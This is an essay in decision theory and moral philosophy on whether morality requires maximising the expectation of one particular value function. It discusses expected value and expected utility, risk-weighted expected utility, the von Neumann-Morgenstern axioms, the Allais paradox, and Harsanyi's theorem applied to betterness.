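# When morality or other norms require maximising the expectation of one particular value function

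## Value, utility and expectation

Decision theory studies how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. In its standard modern form, it requires a rational person's preferences to fit together in certain ways but leaves what she prefers up to her. Many moral philosophers defend a stricter view, on which some outcomes really are better than others, numbers can measure by how much, and a person facing uncertainty ought to pick the option with the best results on average by that measure. People make similar claims outside general ethics. One might think a trustee should do what is best on average for the beneficiary, whatever the trustee herself would like, and some epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) judge degrees of belief by their expected accuracy. In each case, the person can no longer choose the measure or how cautious to be, both of which the standard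 theory leaves up to her.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Michael Zhao describes a case in which both matter. A deadly disease has infected 1,000 people in a large city, and an official must choose between two responses. Response A has a 1/2 probability of saving all 1,000 and otherwise saves no one. Response B is certain to save exactly 400. Zhao assumes that neither response breaks a moral prohibition, such as one against imposing risks of harm on people, and that the official is unsure only about the facts, not about which moral theory is true.

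Three terms are enough to describe her choice. A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, so response A is the prospect of 1,000 saved with probability 1/2 and none saved with probability 1/2. A *value function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that measures how good they are by some standard. The *expectation* of a value function is the sum of an option's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. If an option has outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and V is the value function, the expectation is

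p₁V(x₁) + p₂V(x₂) + … + pₙV(xₙ).

Suppose the value of an outcome is the number of people saved. Then A has an expectation of ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0 = 500, and B has an expectation of 400. An official who maximises this expectation chooses A.

Now suppose that the value of an outcome is the square root of the number saved. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so the expectation of A is about 15.8. The square root of 400 is 20, and B is certain, so its expectation is 20. The official should now choose B. Yet the two functions rank the outcomes in the same order, with 1,000 saved above 400 and 400 above none.

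### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The reversal comes from the gaps between the values. Because A is an even chance between the best outcome and the worst, a little rearranging shows that A has the greater expectation exactly when

V(1,000) − V(400) > V(400) − V(0).

A has the higher expected value if going from 400 saved to 1,000 saved is a bigger improvement than going from none saved to 400. These improvements are 600 and 400 if measured by the number of people saved, but about 11.6 and 20 if measured by the square root of that number. The instruction to maximise an expectation therefore doesn't settle the choice until someone specifies how the improvements compare, and a ranking of the outcomes does not contain that information.

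On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives Mohs's scale of mineral hardness as an example. Talc has hardness 1 and topaz 8, which means that topaz scratches talc. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well. The entry also shows that when expectations are taken on such a scale, the choice of numbers can change which option has the higher expected value. Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If she values being dry without an umbrella at 10, dry with an umbrella at 5 and wet at 0, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 4. If the values are changed to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the order, carrying it has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4.

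Taking expectations requires a *cardinal* scale, one on which differences between values can be compared. Such a scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. In general, such a change replaces V with aV + b, where a is positive. The expectation of aV + b is a times the expectation of V, plus b, so the change preserves the ranking of options by expectation and alters no choice.

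In the disease case, we could change the unit by counting people in hundreds, so that 500 against 400 becomes 5 against 4. We could change the zero by counting deaths as losses instead of rescues as gains. Response A then scores −500 and B −600, so A is still ahead by 100. People's choices, however, can depend on where the zero is set. Zhao cites a well-known experiment by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a large majority preferred a treatment that would save 200 people for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving 600. When the experimenters described the same treatments by the number of deaths, a large majority preferred the risky one. Someone who maximises the expectation of a fixed value function cannot switch in this way. Zhao concedes that this sensitivity to framing weakens the evidence from people's intuitions about such cases, though he needs only the modest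 point that the intuitions often conflict with maximising expected value.

Taking square roots, by contrast, compresses the gaps at the top of the scale more than the gaps at the bottom, so it can change which option has the highest expectation.

### Expected value and expected utility

Someone is *risk-neutral* about a quantity if, when the expectation stays the same, she doesn't care how widely the possible amounts are spread. She is *risk-averse* if she prefers a narrower spread. A person who would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing is risk-averse about money. The official who prefers B is markedly risk-averse about lives saved, since she gives up an expected 100 further rescues to be sure of 400.

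An agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral only relative to a scale. An official who maximises the expected square root of the number of people saved is risk-averse about the number and risk-neutral about its square root. Whether she is risk-averse about *value* depends on which of the two is the correct measure of value, and we can't tell which from her behaviour.

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating expected value theory with expected utility theory. *Expected value theory* is the view that one ought to maximise the expectation of value itself, with no adjustment for risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, takes the value of each outcome in this theory to be "specified by our moral theory", so it does not depend on the chooser's preferences. *Expected utility theory* is the view that rational preferences maximise the expectation of some utility function. A *utility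 function* here is constructed from a person's own preferences among prospects, so that she prefers whichever prospect has the greater expected utility. The representation theorem guarantees that coherent preferences yield such a function, but the function need not be linear in value. For example, an official whose utility function is the square root of the number saved chooses B, which satisfies expected utility theory but violates expected value theory if the value of an outcome is the number saved.

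One cannot derive expected value theory from expected utility theory just by saying that rational people maximise expectations. Zhao finds this inference in the literature and calls it "badly mistaken". The ambiguity of "utility" adds to the confusion. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness, which is a candidate for what has value, whereas contemporary decision theorists mostly use it for a measure of preference.

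The permissive theory is also the younger of the two, as Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal proposed in a letter to Pierre Fermat that when a game of chance breaks off early, each gambler should receive the monetary expectation of his position. Generalised, the proposal is a rule that everyone should maximise expected money. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 that a given sum matters less to someone who already has a lot. It makes sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, but he still had everyone maximise the expectation of the same function. Theorists began to let the function differ from person to person only in the twentieth century. In this respect, moral theories that prescribe a single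 value function are closer to Pascal's and Bernoulli's theories than to the modern textbook theory.

### Weighting the chances

A curved function is one way to represent caution, and the only way in expected utility theory. Lara Buchak objects in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that this merges two different reasons for being careful. Her character Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Both choose a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a curve on which each extra dollar adds less utility, which describes Alice well but seems to misdescribe Bob. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly objects that money could have diminishing marginal value for someone who loves gambling, and that someone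 who values every penny equally could still avoid risks. Decision theorists who think that utility only summarises preferences will deny that Bob has a truer utility function for the curve to misrepresent. But someone who believes in a correct value function cannot give this reply, because on her view there is a fact about how the gaps in value between outcomes compare, whatever Bob or the official prefers.

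The official looks more like Bob than like Alice. It is hard to believe that the last 600 people saved together matter less than the first 400, and Zhao says of a parallel case that inoculating the tenth million children is worth no less than inoculating the first million. So if the official is to be cautious, her reason should not be that later lives are worth less.

Buchak's alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*, in which a separate function of probability expresses how much weight worse outcomes get. For a prospect with two outcomes, call the worse one x₁ and the better one x₂, and let p be the probability of the better one. With a value function in the place of Buchak's utility function, the score is

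V(x₁) + r(p) × [V(x₂) − V(x₁)].

One starts from the worse value, which is guaranteed, and adds the possible gain over it, multiplied by r(p). The risk function r is 0 at probability 0 and 1 at probability 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expectation. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain counts for a quarter of that gain. In Buchak's example, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is then worth $25 to someone who values each dollar equally. Response A scores 0 + ¼ × 1,000 = 250 and B scores 400, so B is preferred, even though every life counts the same. If r is zero for every probability short of certainty, the chooser considers only the worst possible outcome, and A is worth nothing to her.

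With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that better outcome. Take a prospect that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. Its ordinary expectation is $2. With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38. As Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the weight on an outcome depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

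In the disease case, maximising the expected square root and using the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² both favour B, and both treat A as equivalent to saving 250 people for certain. Under either rule, the official would switch to A only if its chance of success rose above about 63 per cent, whereas a risk-neutral official needs just over 40. This agreement depends on the worse outcome being zero. Suppose that the official has already saved 3,000 people in another city, and that the value function covers everyone she saves. A now leads to 4,000 or 3,000 saved, and B to 3,400. The expected square root is about 59.0 for A and 58.3 for B, so that rule now favours A. The risk-weighted formula still favours B, with a score of 3,400 against 3,250 for A.

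Anyone who applies a square root to the value scale therefore has to specify whether counting starts at this outbreak or at the beginning of the official's career. Risk weighting doesn't require this choice, because its rankings, like those of plain expectation, stay the same under any change of zero or unit.

### Two steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory divides the theory into three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm for combining them. If the probabilities are taken as given, a requirement to maximise the expectation of one particular value function needs an argument for the utility function and another for the norm.

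A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the value function. As the square root example shows, two functions can rank outcomes identically but differ on which option has the higher expectation. The argument must therefore establish a cardinal scale, which specifies how large the step from 400 saved to 1,000 is compared with the step from none to 400. Without that scale, advice to maximise the expectation of one's value function does not determine whether the official should choose A or B.

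Something must also justify maximising the expectation of that function instead of treating risk in another way. In Zhao's second case, the function is not in dispute. A contestant playing for charity has won $50,000 and may stake it all on a question worth $1 million, which she has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly. Zhao stipulates that every dollar does as much good as the one before. The gamble has an expectation of $100,000, twice what she has already won, but Zhao still finds it intuitively permissible for her to walk away. If she is obliged to play on, the reason must be something other than the value of the money.

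## What ordinary practical rationality leaves open

The contestant can walk away with her $50,000 and still satisfy every condition of the theorem usually cited to show that rational people maximise expectations. The theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, connects rational preference with maximising the expectation of a function. But that function comes from the person's own preferences, so the theorem does not show that she would be irrational to walk away.

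### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences over a large set of prospects, some of which have other prospects as their possible results. Write {pX, (1 − p)Y} for the prospect of getting X with probability p and Y otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory lists four conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
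- *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and {pA, (1 − p)C}.
- *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, then for any C and any p she likes {pB, (1 − p)C} at least as much as {pA, (1 − p)C}.

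A common defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it will pay to end up where she started. Suppose she is happy to swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C. She will then pay a little to swap C back for A, which leaves her with A and less money. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

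The independence axiom rules out risk weighting. Suppose that, in the disease case, there is a 1/2 probability that a new drug will arrive and save all 1,000 people whatever the official does. She must choose response A or B before she finds out whether it will. If the drug arrives, both responses have the same outcome, so if she preferred B before she heard of the drug, independence requires her to prefer B now.

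An official who uses the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² violates this. Without the drug, she prefers B. With the drug, A has a 3/4 chance of saving everyone and scores 9/16 × 1,000 = 562.5. B saves 400 or 1,000 people with equal probability and scores 400 + ¼ × 600 = 550, so she switches to A. An official who maximises the expected square root of the number saved prefers B in both cases.

### Reading off a utility

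Preferences among prospects contain information about the gaps between outcomes, which a ranking of the outcomes lacks. The encyclopedia's example is someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she finds Bangkok for certain as attractive as a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must get ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Multiplying the first set of utilities by four and adding one gives the second, so the two differ only in their zero and unit.

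We can ask the official the same question, and officials who satisfy all four axioms can answer it differently. Let saving no one have a utility of 0 and saving all 1,000 a utility of 1. An official who is risk-neutral about lives is indifferent between saving 400 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of saving everyone, so for her, saving 400 has a utility of 0.4. An official who maximises the expected square root of the number of lives saved is indifferent when that chance is about 63 per cent, so for her, saving 400 has a utility of about 0.63.

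The risk-weighted official is also indifferent at about 63 per cent. Inferring her utility from that answer would give saving 400 people a value of 0.63, although she scores every life equally. The method works only for someone who evaluates prospects by their expected utility. By the theorem, a person satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she likes one prospect at least as much as another exactly when its expectation of u is at least as great. Any two functions that represent her preferences in this way differ only in their zero and unit.

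The proof derives its numbers from preferences alone and doesn't require them to match lives, happiness or any other independent standard. The figure of 0.63 measures how much risk an official would take to save the other 600 people, not how good it is to save 400. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two holidaymakers might both be indifferent at 3/4, though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it only the best of several poor options. A moral theory that adds up benefits to different people therefore needs another source for its common scale.

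### What the instruction to maximise adds

In a passage of *Rational preference* that Zhao quotes, James Dreier (1996) drew from this the awkward conclusion that telling someone to maximise her expected utility does not tell her what to do. If she violates the axioms, no utility function represents her preferences, so she has nothing to maximise. If she satisfies them, whatever she prefers already has the greatest expected utility, because we constructed the function to make that true.

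Zhao concludes that it is a tautology that rational agents maximise expected utility, because it only says that people whose preferences meet certain conditions have preferences that meet those conditions. The claim that we ought to maximise expected *moral value* is a substantive moral claim, and it could be false even if the tautology is true. Zhao illustrates this with a moral rule to maximise the logarithm of expected moral value. Taken literally, the example fails because a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the rule would rank options just as expected moral value does. It works if we take the logarithm of each possible value first and then the expectation. If all the values are positive, someone who follows that rule satisfies the four axioms and is risk-averse about moral value. Zhao's list of the axioms also omits independence, without which the risk-weighted official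 would count as maximising expected utility.

Dreier's point still leaves the axioms with content. Buchak distinguishes a narrow reading of the norm, on which you should maximise the expectation of the utility function you have, from a wide reading, on which there should be *some* function whose expectation your preferences maximise. Only the wide reading is equivalent to the axioms. The risk-weighted official violates the norm on this reading, because her preferences with and without the drug are inconsistent. She could make them consistent by preferring A in both cases or B in both cases. Even if morality requires A, the axioms give her no reason to choose the first change over the second.

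### Formalists and realists

Whether the narrow reading makes sense depends on what utility is. *Formalists* think a utility function is only a convenient way to describe preferences. On their view, anyone who has a utility function maximises its expectation, so the only norm is to satisfy the axioms. *Psychological realists* think utility measures something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Some realists hold that this quantity is partly defined by its role in producing preferences, while others take preferences to be only evidence of it.

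On the second kind of realism, a person can satisfy the axioms and still fail to maximise her own utility. Suppose Bob wants every dollar as much as the one before, but always chooses as if he were maximising the expected square root of his money. He satisfies the axioms, but the function whose expectation he maximises does not measure his desires. Buchak notes that this kind of realist needs a further principle to connect the function in the theorem with the person's actual utility function.

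Is Bob making a mistake? Decision theorists often say that rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends. On this view, if Bob knew where each act would lead, he should choose the one whose outcome he wants most. When he doesn't know, he needs some way to weigh the possible outcomes. According to expected utility theory, he should choose the means that will serve his ends best *on average*, by his own standards. Buchak regards this as a substantive answer to a real philosophical question, so a realist can accept that Bob's desires have definite strengths and still ask whether he must maximise the average.

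Buchak also proposes that consistent preferences involve three kinds of consistency: in one's desires, in one's beliefs, and in how one connects the two to choices. Axioms weaker than the standard ones still yield a utility function and a probability function for someone who maximises something other than expected utility. Such a person could give more weight to worse outcomes without being confused about what she wants or how likely she is to get it.

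The best-known evidence that reasonable people do something like this is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, and both pay nothing on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

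No utility function of money fits both preferences. If you prefer the sure $2,400, then

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0).

If you prefer the $2,500 prospect in the second choice, then 0.33u(2,500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0). Subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the previous inequality. Yet people who have both preferences can explain them. In the first choice they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and in the second they will probably get nothing anyway.

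Philosophers disagree about whether this shows a fault in the people or in the axioms. Peter Hammond, whose argument Buchak reports, derived the substantive axioms from the idea that we should value acts only for their consequences and from some principles about making choices in sequence. Thoma (2017), however, argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory are not general requirements of instrumental rationality. If Thoma is right, ordinary rationality leaves open the attitude to risk as well as the value function.

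A third response is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is arguably worse than simply getting nothing, because of the regret. If we count these as two different outcomes, the preferences no longer conflict with independence. But if we may always split outcomes in this way, we can make any preferences fit the axioms, and then nobody can fail to be rational. One solution, which the encyclopedia attributes to several philosophers, is to limit which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about. Such a limit is a claim about which desires are reasonable, and it does not follow from the axioms.

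### Maximising expected goodness

The argument so far has assumed that practical rationality starts from preferences, an assumption Ralph Wedgwood rejects in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*. He describes as *neo-Humean* the view that rational choices maximise expected utility, where utility measures preference. The name comes from David Hume, who held that reason cannot criticise our basic desires. Wedgwood's own *neo-Aristotelian* view is that rational choices maximise the expectation of a kind of objective goodness. He argues that the neo-Humean view fails on its own terms, because preferences, as its defenders must understand them, lack the structure that utility requires.

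Wedgwood first objects that proofs of representation theorems require a person to have preferences over infinitely many prospects. A preference is a mental state that takes some cognitive effort, and human minds are finite, so he doubts that anyone could have so many, let alone that rationality could require them to. Defenders of expected utility usually reply that a rational person's preferences need only be *extendible* to a complete and consistent set. Wedgwood points out that many different extensions may be possible, each with its own utility function. A formalist then has to accept a family of functions, while a realist might still believe in a single one but could not use the theorem to establish it.

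He then considers three accounts of what a preference is. The first is that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. But likings are partial and often conflict. You can enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without being irrational, and such mixed feelings do not produce a consistent ranking.

Perhaps a preference is instead a kind of choice. But what we choose between two options can depend on what else is available. Suppose you are deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church, and neither seems better, though they don't seem exactly equal either. You could reasonably choose either. Suppose you are then also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary. You would no longer choose the original army job, but you could still choose the church. So you would choose the church over the original army job when there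 are three options, but have no preference between them when there are only two. No single assignment of utilities to the options can represent both facts.

The remaining answer is that to prefer A to B is to judge A better. But beliefs come in degrees. Suppose you are 51 per cent confident that A is very slightly better than B, and 49 per cent confident that B is dramatically better. It seems rational to choose B. To get this result, we have to say that you prefer whichever option has the greater expected goodness, given your degrees of belief. These preferences do satisfy the coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence. But then your expectations about goodness are guiding your choice, and Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are redundant.

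This argument works only if the three answers cover everything that a neo-Humean could mean. Daniel Hausman, for instance, proposes that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", and says that this is not the ordinary sense of the word. Wedgwood treats these evaluations as value judgements, arguing that Hausman never explains how the two differ. That gives Hausman something to explain, but does not show that he cannot explain it. Economists who ascribe preferences only to predict behaviour can ignore the argument, as Wedgwood accepts.

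Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that rationality itself requires the official to maximise expected value, because Wedgwood thinks it is permissible to be risk-averse about any kind of good that we understand before we have a theory of rational choice. On his view, one may take 100 units of such a good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble has an expectation of 100.5. The goodness in his theory must therefore be of a special kind, suited to the theory's purposes, which he calls *choiceworthiness*. Elsewhere in the literature, the word means how strongly reasons support an option.

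If the choiceworthiness of each result is proportional to the number of people saved, the official should choose response A, and if it is proportional to the square root of that number, she should choose B. Wedgwood's argument does not determine which is correct. His view does improve in one respect on the instruction that Dreier criticised. People have beliefs about choiceworthiness, so they can fail to choose the option with the most expected choiceworthiness, whereas nobody whose preferences satisfy the axioms can fail to prefer what maximises the utility constructed from them. But Wedgwood assumes that rational choice maximises the expectation of something and argues only about what that is, so his paper offers no independent support for the second step of the requirement, the justification of the expectation. Because of the army and church case, he also makes choiceworthiness relative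 to the set of available options and sometimes only a partial ranking, which makes it a poor candidate for a single value function over outcomes.

One can also apply the axioms to the betterness relation instead of to preference, as John Broome did when he reinterpreted a theorem about preferences that John Harsanyi had used to argue for utilitarianism. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez objects in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that such a theory cannot guide action, since we cannot use the betterness relation itself in practical reasoning. Wedgwood's view partly meets this objection, because an agent who doesn't know which option is better can still have degrees of belief about how good each one is and act on those.

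Robert, in a book on the theory of choice under risk, similarly argues that people ought to maximise choiceworthiness. Robert adds that maximising choiceworthiness and maximising rational preference sometimes lead to different choices even in commonplace situations, so the dispute is not just about what to call the function.

### Acting on beliefs about value

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, reaches a similar position using the *enkratic principle*, on which rationality requires you to do whatever you fully believe you objectively ought to do. What you *objectively* ought to do depends on how the world is, while what you *subjectively* ought to do depends on your beliefs. If you want gin and mistake a glass of petrol for it, you have subjective reason to drink and objective reason not to. Tarsney identifies what rationality requires with what you subjectively ought to do.

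The relevant beliefs are about how to satisfy your desires on the Humean conception, and about which options are good or choiceworthy on the enkratic conception. Tarsney illustrates the difference with a would-be ascetic who sincerely believes that he has most reason to fast in the desert, but also believes that a life of drunken revelry would best satisfy his desires. Rationality requires him to choose the revelry on the Humean conception and the fast on the enkratic one. If both conceptions applied, he would be irrational whatever he did. Dreier finds Humeanism very attractive, and a Humean can ask why a belief about value should matter to someone it does not move at all. Tarsney holds that the belief gives that person a reason even then.

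If Tarsney is right, someone who is certain that she ought to maximise expected lives saved is irrational if she doesn't, even if her preferences satisfy the axioms. But this requirement depends on her beliefs, which may be wrong. An official who is certain that caution is right is rationally required to choose response B, even if the correct moral theory favours A. Tarsney largely sets aside beliefs without good justification, because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires us to act on them or revise them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because well-supported beliefs can also be false. Rationality therefore requires people to maximise the correct function only if they believe it is correct, or if their evidence requires them to believe this.

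The enkratic conception also leaves open how to treat risk. The principle covers someone who is certain what she ought to do. For someone who is unsure, Tarsney describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as only one version of the conception. Like Wedgwood, he gives value a place within rationality, but the general conception does not imply that we should be risk-neutral about value.

### Three senses of "required"

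Suppose that morality requires officials to maximise the expected number of people saved. Our official always maximises the expected square root of that number, so she chooses B in the disease case. She satisfies all four axioms, and her choices would remain consistent over a thousand such cases, but she has violated the supposed moral requirement.

Whether she was also irrational *given her moral beliefs* is a separate question. On the enkratic conception, if she is certain that morality requires A and that nothing outweighs it, she should have chosen A, and her consistency does not make her choice rational. If she is certain that morality requires B, she did what rationality requires, and choosing A would have been irrational. A Humean would look at her desires instead and might find nothing to criticise in either case. If she is unsure which moral theory is true, she needs some rule for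 weighing the theories.

A third claim is that *all her reasons together* require A. If choosing A would end her career, someone might agree that morality requires A but deny that she has most reason, all things considered, to choose it. The third claim coincides with the first if moral reasons always override other reasons, or if there are no other reasons. Tarsney leans towards the view that all objective reasons are moral, but he does not rely on it.

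Zhao's thesis that we should maximise expected moral value is a claim of the first kind. A successful argument for it would show that the official acts wrongly when she chooses B. To show that she is also irrational on the enkratic conception, one would have to show that she believes the argument's conclusion or that her evidence requires her to believe it.

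## How moral betterness can fix the function

The axioms permit the official to be cautious, so an argument that she acts wrongly in choosing response B must start from something other than her preferences. John Broome starts from the *betterness relation*, which ranks outcomes or prospects by how good they are and may differ from anyone's preferences. There is one such ranking for each person, based on how good things are for her, and another, *general* betterness, that takes everyone into account.

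If general betterness satisfies the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to it as it does to preferences, but the values now depend on how good the prospects are. If saving 400 people for certain is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of saving all 1,000, then saving 400 has a value of 0.4. An official who is indifferent only at 63 per cent is then mistaken about value, even if her preferences are consistent.

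### The coherence of good

In *The Coherence of Good*, a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) argues that general betterness and each person's betterness relation satisfy the axioms. The most direct way to show this would be to match each betterness relation with some rational person's preferences, then rely on the case that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. Broome concludes that this approach cannot wholly succeed. One difficulty is that a parent can rationally prefer something worse for herself because it is better for her child, so her rational preferences need not match her own good. He therefore extends the defence of the axioms to betterness relations themselves.

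One argument for transitivity is that "better than" is a comparative, like "taller than". If B is taller than A and C is taller than B, then C is taller than A, and we can see this without a theory of rationality. One can defend independence by pointing out that only one possible state of the world will come about. If a coin lands heads, nothing that would have happened on tails exists to make things better or worse. So it seems that the goodness of what happens on heads should count in the same way whatever would have happened on tails. This condition is called *separability across states*.

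Peter Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, rejects separability across states because it rules out risk aversion, and he sees little reason to think that moral goodness must satisfy it. His objection is too broad. The official who maximises an expected square root treats the states separately, yet she is risk-averse about lives. Separability does exclude the caution of the risk-weighted official. Someone who finds that kind of caution reasonable for herself may well think that it belongs in morality too. The remark that only one state will occur doesn't obviously refute her, since she can say that how good a *prospect* is depends on all its possible outcomes together.

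Vallentyne also doubts that moral goodness is complete, continuous or even transitive in the required sense. Continuity, for example, rules out giving one consideration absolute priority over another. He makes these points only briefly and refers to an earlier article for details. For a single person's good, however, he grants Broome completeness, transitivity, continuity and separability across states.

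### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if betterness satisfies the axioms, this tells us only that some function represents it. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows down what the function can be when a prospect affects several people. He stated it for preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics* (2019), states it for betterness, with these premises:

- Each person's betterness relation among prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
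- General betterness among prospects satisfies them too.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall, and if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

"Ex ante" means that we judge how good a prospect is for each person before the uncertainty resolves. Given the premises, the value of any prospect x is a sum,

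V(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x),

where the expectation of V represents general betterness and the expectation of each uᵢ represents what is better for person i.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why this holds by imagining that we hand out fruit to two people, Ann and Bob. In a condensed version of their argument, let (a, b) be the outcome in which Ann gets a and Bob gets b, and let 0 be the worst thing that either can get. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin. The first leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Because V represents general betterness by its expectation, it follows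 that

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so we can set V(0, 0) = 0. Doubling both sides then gives

V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

The first term on the right depends only on what Ann gets. When Bob gets 0 whatever happens, ex ante Pareto implies that general betterness agrees with what is better for Ann, so V(a, 0) serves as her utility function. Likewise, V(0, b) serves as Bob's.

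Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the same utility function can be used for everyone if we add the assumption that outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Their proof also assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another.

Stating the theorem for betterness avoids a problem that arises when we state it for preferences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that if people's preferences and society's all satisfy the axioms, and society's also respect the Pareto principle, then everyone must assign the same probability to every event, which real people seldom do. But how good a prospect is for Ann need not depend on what she believes, so we can use a single set of probabilities for everyone's good.

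### Caution about the total

The theorem does not allow an official to be cautious about the total. Suppose numbers measure how well off Ann and Bob will be, and a fair coin toss determines what they get.

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expectation for each | Expected total | Expected square root of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.4, 4.4 | 0, 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| Y | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

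Someone who maximises the expected square root of the total chooses Y, because Y guarantees a total of 4 while X risks a total of 0. But X is better for both Ann and Bob, even if they are very cautious about their own lives, because each has an even chance of getting something under either prospect and would get more under X. Choosing Y makes both of them worse off, before the toss, for the sake of a total that neither of them experiences. Applying the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² to the total gives the same result, since X scores ¼ × 8.8 = 2.2 and Y scores 4.

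Caution is compatible with the theorem only if it applies to what each person gets separately. If we take the square root of what each person gets and then add, the expectation is about 2.10 for X and 2 for Y, so X is better, as ex ante Pareto requires. Vallentyne finds Broome's version of ex ante Pareto plausible when the same people exist whatever we do, but he cannot accept it and also think that moral goodness is averse to risk about the total in the way that favours Y.

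A defender of Y could give up ex ante Pareto. On what economists call the *ex post* approach, an outcome that is better for everyone is better overall, but the same need not hold for prospects. In the coin case, neither prospect is better for everyone both on heads and on tails, so this weaker principle permits Y. Broome once argued for the ex post approach, but in 1990 he described a powerful objection to it. The approach needs a firm distinction between outcomes and prospects, but what we call an outcome usually has uncertain results. A swim may bring on cramp, for example, and a swimmer with cramp may drown. Broome does not think the objection conclusive, because complete descriptions of how the world might turn out could count as outcomes. A more basic question is whom the extra caution is for. The defender of Y can answer that it is bad if everybody loses at once, but this has to be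 bad in a way that isn't bad for Ann or for Bob.

The same reasoning applies to the disease case. Suppose all that matters in the outbreak is whether each of the 1,000 people survives, and survival is equally good for each. Response A gives everyone a 1/2 chance of survival. If response B saves 400 people chosen by lot, it gives everyone a 2/5 chance. A is then better for all 1,000, so ex ante Pareto alone implies that it is better overall.

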